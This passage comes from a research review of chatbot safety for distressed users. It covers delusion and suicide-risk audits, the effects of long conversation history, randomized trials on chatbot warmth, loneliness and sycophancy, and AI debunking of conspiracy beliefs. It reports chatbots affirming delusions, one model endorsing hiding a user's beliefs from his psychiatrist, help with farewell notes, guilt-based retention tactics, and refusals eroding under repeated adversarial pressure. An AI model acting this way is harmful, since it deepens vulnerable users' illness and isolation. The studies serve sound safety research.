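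Replies were most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things got safer replies. This suggests that the danger often comes from the combination of a user's disorder and what the user wants. For example, reassurance that is harmless to a healthy person may keep an anxious person from facing what they fear.

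### Does a long conversation make the replies worse?

Scores in that audit got worse as the conversations went on, partly because the simulated user was designed to stop as soon as it obtained a failure. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe, during a conversation with GPT-5 Instant, that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave this history to five models as if each had written Anima's replies itself. The models answered the same 12 test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116 turns. They answered four more messages with the full history only. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for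 risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion, and for protective ones, such as questioning it.

| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The history made GPT-4o much less safe, raising its risk score from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no history but called itself an emergent mind when it had the full history. With half the history, it endorsed hiding Lee's beliefs from his psychiatrist. GPT-5.2's safety score, however, rose from 1.71 to 2.71 once it had the first 50 turns, and it began citing Lee's earlier messages as reasons for concern. Claude Opus 4.5 also became safer overall, but with the full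 history it sometimes accepted the delusion's premises in its arguments, telling Lee that his awakening was real while warning him not to recruit followers.

*DelusionEval* uses real conversations, and its results for newer models are less reassuring. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of the 19 logs in their earlier study. They gave each model the log up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then returned to the original log for the next message. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. With more history, GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behavior and discouraged violence less often.

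The two results may be compatible. With no history, GPT-5.2 received only one odd message, while the first 50 turns gave it plenty of evidence that Lee was unwell. In *DelusionEval*, even the short version usually contained enough to cause concern, so the extra messages may have added little new evidence while making the models more likely to continue as before. Claude's safety score in the Lee test loosely fits this explanation, since it rose from 1.96 to 2.79 with half the history and fell to 2.47 with all of it. But Nicholls and colleagues used one invented history and mostly one reply per test message, so that drop could easily be noise.

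One likely source of the pressure is the chatbot's own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues had found in real logs that a chatbot's delusional messages predicted more such messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. Later replies were safer than in an unedited copy by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, a small difference that hadn't clearly faded after five exchanges. Imitation of earlier replies can't be the whole explanation, because in *DelusionEval* the effect of conversation length on delusional behavior remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies showed the same behavior.

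Correcting a bad reply afterwards may work less well than removing it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried prompts such as an instruction to be honest, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5. The models pushed back, then returned to affirming the simulated user's claims within a few turns. When Luthra presented the same claims on their own, the models criticized them correctly. The test was small, but it suggests that these failures don't come from a lack of knowledge.

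Repeated requests also make models less likely to refuse on topics outside mental health. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used a program to repeatedly press three openly available models for dangerous information or medical advice. The share of safe replies fell from at least 85 percent initially to between 15 and 44 percent after about 50 replies.

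### How newer models compare

*DelusionEval* compares model generations most directly, because every model answered the same real messages. The table shows how often replies contained delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion, and how often they facilitated harm.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behavior | Facilitated harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original logs | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
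| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Every model did better than the original logs on both measures, but that isn't evidence of progress, because the researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly and almost any second attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, had far lower (better) scores when retested. Moore and colleagues add that the original conversations may have involved memory or hidden instructions that their test left out. The GPT-4o retest is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 showed over two-thirds less delusional behavior than GPT-4o did in that retest. Newer models weren't always better, as the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 percent, better than GPT-4o.

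A model can score low for harmful behavior and still do little to help. The small model Qwen3.5-9B showed little delusional behavior, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 percent of the replies tested for that, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 for concerning behavior on the scale from 1 to 10, but a Claude model had played the user and other Claude models had scored the replies. When the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, it averaged 1.9, still lower than the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, had received from the Claude judge. The team didn't retest the other chatbots, so it's unclear how GPT-5 would have scored them.

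Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran the largest test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction for users whose distress should have been apparent. Newer models often gave this help while also telling the user to seek support. ChatGPT did both in its replies to Sophie Rottenberg in the winter of 2024–25, so this problem has persisted longer than the more obvious ones. OpenAI told Axios that the report shows "encouraging progress", Google said Gemini continues to improve, and Anthropic said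 such reports show where its safeguards work and where they can improve.

A smaller evaluation by the company Mpathic had a similar result. Six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Chatbots can also err by raising the alarm too early. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who slides from mild odd experiences into psychotic ideas. They recorded when each model first suggested that this might be a mental health problem:

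| Model | First day |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Never |

Sterna and colleagues consider day 3 premature. But their script had no healthy user, so it can't show how often Haiku would tell someone who was only tired and stressed to see a psychiatrist. They also found that models that recognized a problem responded to it differently. GPT-5.1 Instant never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 24 of the 30 days. Nobody has shown which is better for the user. Someone advised to take a break might call a friend, or might switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

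None of these comparisons include apps designed for companionship. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which simulated users in a suicidal crisis talked to the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. An AI judge flagged an average of 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation in the companion apps, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3, 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 still contained at least one flag. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors but not the judge's labels, so the absolute numbers are uncertain. Labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between the companion apps and GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, unless the judge mistook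 the apps' affectionate style for harm.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the clinicians judged that 44 percent of the exchanges read as genuine, another 36 percent were broadly plausible, and only 1 percent were clearly artificial. But the simulated users were instructed to cause a failure within ten exchanges. Real users mostly want something else from the chatbot, and some of the logs in the last section run to tens of thousands of messages. The failure rates in such an audit therefore can't be taken as the rates that real users encounter.

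Transluce tried to close this gap with help from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned their users' chats and sent it anonymized patterns but not the chats themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones. These patterns are probably the best available source on how people in distress write to chatbots. However, two of the companies being tested supplied material for the test, and outsiders can't check how well the patterns represent the chats.

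The chatbot in a test may also differ from the real product. Researchers usually reach models through an interface for software developers, which lacks the consumer app's memory, hidden instructions and extra safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares the app with the developer interface and notes that OpenAI may switch a user in a sensitive conversation from GPT-4o to another model. A test of GPT-4o through the developer interface would miss that safeguard, along with any harm caused by the app's memory.

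Even a perfectly realistic test would measure what the chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader. Nobody knows whether a drop from 50 to 16 percent in delusional replies would prevent any hospital admissions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) seems to come closer because it measures changes in the user's language, but its users are also programs, built from the posting histories of real Reddit users. They used more delusion-related language as they talked with chatbots, and the increase was much smaller when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user currently sounded. A program that continues a conversation about whether reality is fake will tend to produce more talk of fake reality, whereas a person might lose interest, stop for the night and feel differently in the morning.

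## Randomized trials on mood, loneliness and attachment

Researchers can test whether chatbots make people lonelier or more attached to them by randomly assigning volunteers to different chatbots. They can't test this with simulated users, who cannot become lonelier or grow attached. The most detailed trials of this kind come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them, with 3,534 British adults in total.

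### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues changed a model's internal calculations to vary how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. They define a warm chatbot as one that jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own and takes a growing personal interest in the user. A cold one is formal and keeps to the task. A written instruction can also produce either style, but the researchers avoided this method because a participant can undo the instruction by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend.

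A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

When the multiplier λ is 1, the vector pushes the model toward warmth at full strength. At λ = −1 it pushes equally hard toward coldness, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. To find the vector, the researchers used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm and one cold reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable.

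They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals are open to researchers. In a preliminary study with 297 people, warmth ratings rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different style, the steered model's warmth score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only a written instruction changed by about four points.

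However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the warm chatbots were presumably more sycophantic too, so the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### Four weeks of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot with one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up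 survey about a month later.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the main trial. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, which express a difference relative to how much people vary.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
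| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm chatbots lost most of their advantage in appeal over the month because participants tired of them and came to like the cold ones more. Participants never rated the warm chatbots as more helpful.

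Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less. In the trial, liking for the warm chatbots fell, while sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all settings and slightly faster with the warm ones. The researchers call this sadness separation distress and treat it as a sign of wanting.

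That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because separation distress was measured with a single question and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People may feel much the same when any regular activity ends, even one they had begun to find dull. The six-point gap between warm and cold chatbots is stronger evidence, because both groups were about to lose their chatbot.

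The researchers also measured behavior by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offering them the chance to say goodbye on unpaid time. About 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 percent said goodbye after one session. But people with warm chatbots did not say goodbye significantly more often than people with cold ones, partly because goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting. The behavioral test therefore doesn't support the average difference in reported sadness.

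Kirk and colleagues then checked whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or roughly 25 percent of people instead of 21. The figure is one in 11 when emotional conversations with a warm chatbot are compared with political conversations with a cold one. These figures don't count addicted people, because a small rise in wanting and a small fall in liking were enough to qualify. The jump in sadness in the last week would also have pushed many people's wanting upward.

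### Dose and exposure

The effects peaked at the moderate setting, λ = 0.5, where people found the chatbot most appealing, grew most attached to it and were most inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. Appeal and attachment were both lower at λ = 1, possibly because the chatbot's displays of emotion struck people as excessive.

To see where commercial products fall on this curve, the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. Five doses are too few to locate the peak precisely, but the results suggest that companies could increase attachment without making their chatbots extremely affectionate. If companies train on users' immediate reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks, they will overestimate how much people will like that warmth a month later.

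The effects of a chatbot's warmth may build up over repeated conversations. A month after a single session, warmth had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, but it affected both after four weeks of conversations. However, people in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation, so some of the difference could come from the single session's effects fading over the month. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

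*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a chatbot's memory mostly made no difference. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered previous sessions, some had one that used their answers to a long questionnaire, and some had one that knew nothing about them. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated conversations than on personalization. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how much of the change over the five days would have occurred without one. It also gave participants a new topic each day, so it barely tests the worry that memory lets a delusional story continue from one chat to the next.

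### What the result on health compares

The finding of no effect on emotional or social health is fairly precise, since the intervals in the table include only tiny average differences. But those are differences between warm and cold chatbots, so they would also be zero if both kinds had made people lonelier by the same amount.

The topic of conversation did have a small effect. People who discussed emotional issues ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. To check whether the emotional conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Compared with that group, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better after a month of political conversations and about the same after a month of emotional ones. (The published interval for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit it,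 so there is probably a misprint.) The researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That is possible, but the comparison with the one-session group is not randomized, and it is the only one in the two trials that comes close to comparing a chatbot with no chatbot.

Conversations with warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more in the moment, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month. A user could therefore truthfully report feeling better after one chat and still be no better off after 20.

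### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which came earlier. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each of the nine groups had one way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as use that is hard to control.

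An early version of the paper reported several differences between the groups. For example, people assigned personal conversations seemed to end up lonelier but less dependent. The revised abstract instead reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

People usually cite the trial for finding that participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But the trial randomized only how participants talked to the chatbot and what they talked about, not for how long, so this comparison is as open to selection bias as a survey.

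Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened in people's lives during the month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may well talk to the chatbot more and finish the study lonelier, even if the conversations helped. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how long each person uses the chatbot, or at least encourage a randomly chosen group to use it more.

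On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent less time with other people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about belonging and relationships) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

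People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a good one, but their social health scores did not change more than other people's. This is another correlation, because the trial did not randomize how humanlike people found Replika. A weaker correlation of the same kind appeared among the word-game players, some of whom attributed a mind to the games.

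Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 players. This is reassuring about people who receive a companion chatbot from a researcher, but people who seek one out may react differently.

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*,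 a review of research on companion chatbots, De Freitas (2026) objects that the student pairs had briefly met in person first and that the chatbot may have had no memory. Both points could partly explain why the chatbot did worse than a human, though students who texted a classmate may also have gained an actual friend.

De Freitas cites his own experiments, in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the moment about as well as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. This pattern fits the short-lived improvements in mood in the UK trial.

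The largest trial found signs of harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper on 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness, more depressed mood and less satisfaction with life than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that a conversation may sometimes prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out.

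This seems to contradict the Replika trial, but the two differ greatly in size. With n people in each group, the smallest difference a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's initial scores. For the Replika trial, with about 78 people in each group, that is 0.45, a difference most people would notice in themselves. For the French trial it is 0.05. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect that the French researchers detected. By the same reasoning, the French effect may be too small to matter to a typical user. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is impossible to tell.

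The comparison groups differed as well. The word-game players also spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen, whereas the French comparison group had no daily task. Some of the increase in loneliness could therefore come from adding any solitary task to people's days. But a few minutes of typing would be unlikely to affect mealtimes, so the time spent on the task is probably not the whole explanation. Sycophancy might also contribute. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one.

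### A chatbot built for wellbeing

The clearest benefits come from a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks. By the end, those students reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their sense of belonging grew, and their loneliness fell slightly faster than among students on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change measurably.

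There are several reasons for caution. Every outcome was measured by questionnaire, and students' answers may have been influenced by knowing they were on a waiting list or by expecting a new app to help. The researchers found improvements over time in six of the 12 main outcomes, but none of the six would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it.

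Flourish's design offers a plausible reason why it might help where other chatbots don't. Sunnie asks about the user's mood, has a short conversation and then suggests something to do, such as paying someone a compliment, having a meaningful conversation or going for a walk. If this works, it leads users back to other people. A general chatbot isn't designed to do this and will discuss a quarrel for as long as the user wants. Some companion apps are designed to keep users from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of five major ones that all used tactics such as guilt, for instance by having the chatbot say that it exists only for the user.

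Reviews of the wider literature weakly support the same conclusion. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* rates the evidence as stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for companion chatbots. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials of chatbots and robots with 190 participants and finds no significant effect on loneliness. The estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a large harm.

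The Flourish and French trials don't show that purpose-built chatbots help and general ones harm, because the participants and their chatbot use also differed. The Flourish participants were American students who used the app for perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week, while the French participants were adults assigned to a month of personal conversations. A much better test would randomly assign people from the same group to Flourish or an ordinary chatbot for the same amount of time.

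### Rare harms and people in crisis

None of these trials is large enough to rule out rare, severe harm. About 800 people in the UK trial had a warm chatbot for the month. Suppose such a chatbot triggered a psychotic episode in one in 1,000 users a month, which would mean a million episodes a month among a billion users. The chance of seeing no case among 800 people would be 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45 percent.

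Averages would not reveal the problem either. If one person in 100 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the group's average emotional health would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations. That is well within the range of effects the UK trial could not rule out. A person who became seriously ill would also be likely to stop answering surveys. About nine percent of those who started the conversations didn't finish, though the dropout rate was similar for all the chatbots.

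These samples include few people at high risk. Researchers often exclude people in crisis to protect them, and someone like Dana, who is convinced that her former manager is plotting against her, is unlikely to sign up for a month of scheduled conversations and questionnaires. Guingrich and Graziano compared more and less vulnerable users of Replika and found no difference in how much the two groups thought it had affected their relationships. But the vulnerable group had only 31 people, and the researchers defined vulnerability by traits such as low self-esteem and loneliness, not psychosis or suicidal intent.

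Ethical safeguards also make the chatbots in trials safer than some that people use at home. In a pilot for the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional tone of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. They had little ethical choice, but the change targeted one of the behaviors most likely to harm someone in distress.

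The other large gap is in how much participants used the chatbot. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours over the month, which is less than the girl in Aquilina's case report sometimes spent with her chatbot in one night. Surveys can follow people for longer, as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did with Character.AI users for about a year, but they don't randomly assign participants.

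## Randomized experiments on beliefs and conduct toward others

A chatbot might convince someone that a colleague has wronged them without changing their mood. Trials that measure only mood and loneliness would not detect that effect, but researchers can test for it in minutes. They randomly assign volunteers to versions of a chatbot that behave differently, have them discuss a quarrel or a doubtful belief with it, and then ask what they think and what they intend to do.

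### Quarrels and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the writer in every post. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. These tests date from March to August 2025, so current models may side with the writer less often.

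The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the adviser took the person's side.

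| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, second experiment (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being in the right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

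The effects on judgment and repair were smallest in the most realistic test, where people discussed their own quarrels. Their willingness to repair averaged roughly 4.4 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.9 with the other, so even people whose chatbot agreed with them leaned toward making peace.

The experiments probably overstate the effect of agreement alone. In the live chats, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, so some of the difference may come from its criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot and a group with no AI, but it tracked people's attitudes to their relationships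 over time, not the outcome of one quarrel.

Whether an apology was the right response also depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's voters had blamed the person, so an apology was arguably right. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Someone who decided not to apologize to a bullying relative may have made the better choice.

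In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement affected them just as much. Labeling a chatbot as a machine therefore seems to offer little protection. The agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This fits the Bayesian model, in which the users most at risk wrongly believed that the chatbot picked its facts at random.

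All the ratings in the table measure opinions or intentions. The closest measure of conduct is a message that people in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person. Of those whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose adviser had agreed. But the other person was also imaginary, so apologizing had no real consequences.

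Agreement from a chatbot seems to have similar effects in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

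### Why agreeable evidence raises confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each of 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them three more numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

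Suppose someone guesses that the numbers are even and rise by two. If the chatbot picks an example to fit that guess, such as 8-10-12, the example also fits the true rule, so it can't expose the mistake, but it looks like strong support for the guess. The true rule allows 1,000 triples of even numbers up to 20, counting different orders and repeats, and only eight of them rise by two. Someone who thinks the chatbot draws at random from the triples that obey the rule will give 8-10-12 a 1 in 8 chance under the guessed rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one. By Bayes' rule, that multiplies the odds of the wrong guess by 125. But the chatbot would have shown an example like this whichever rule was true.

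Batista and Griffiths prove that rational users learn nothing from such examples as a group. If people make each guess as often as they think it likely to be right, and the chatbot draws its example from the guess, then on average

P(rule | old and new examples) = P(rule | old examples)

Suppose 60 of 100 users guess the narrow rule and 40 guess the true one. After the chatbot shows each user examples that fit their guess, about 60 will still believe the narrow rule and about 40 the true one, but nearly all of them will be more confident than before.

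The experiment compared several ways of choosing examples, all of which obeyed the true rule:

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showed random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

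People using the chatbot with no special instructions found the rule about as rarely as people using the one told to confirm their guesses. People given random examples found it five times as often as those using the uninstructed chatbot. This is the clearest result on discovery, although it comes from an exploratory comparison. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Contradicting examples may have helped less than random ones because they still allowed another narrow guess. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "rises by two" but fits "rises in equal steps".

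Even with random examples, about 70 percent of people never found the rule. Most of them became less sure of a wrong answer. More people also dropped out of this group, with 16.1 percent giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. If the same share gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the success rate would be about 25 percent instead of 29.5 percent, still far above the other groups' rates.

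Batista and Griffiths told a fifth chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions on choosing examples, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule. This result gives no sign that users did worse with the praising chatbot than with the uninstructed one. If the harm comes mostly from which evidence a chatbot presents, a company that removed all flattery from its chatbot would leave most of the harm in place.

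### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. A control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20 percent, for example from 80 percent sure to 64, and the effect remained two months later.

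The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's screening rules didn't match those used in the analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The finding still looks sound. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people and the reduction is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

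Chatbots seem to reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting facts. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue, the effect persisted through most of the changes. A chatbot may also reduce belief when few facts are available, which matters for someone like Dana, the invented user, because it has no facts about her former manager. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable situation with experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, and of the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Among people who suspected a conspiracy (472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second), those who discussed it with a chatbot became about seven points out of 100 less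 sure than those who debated cats and dogs with one.

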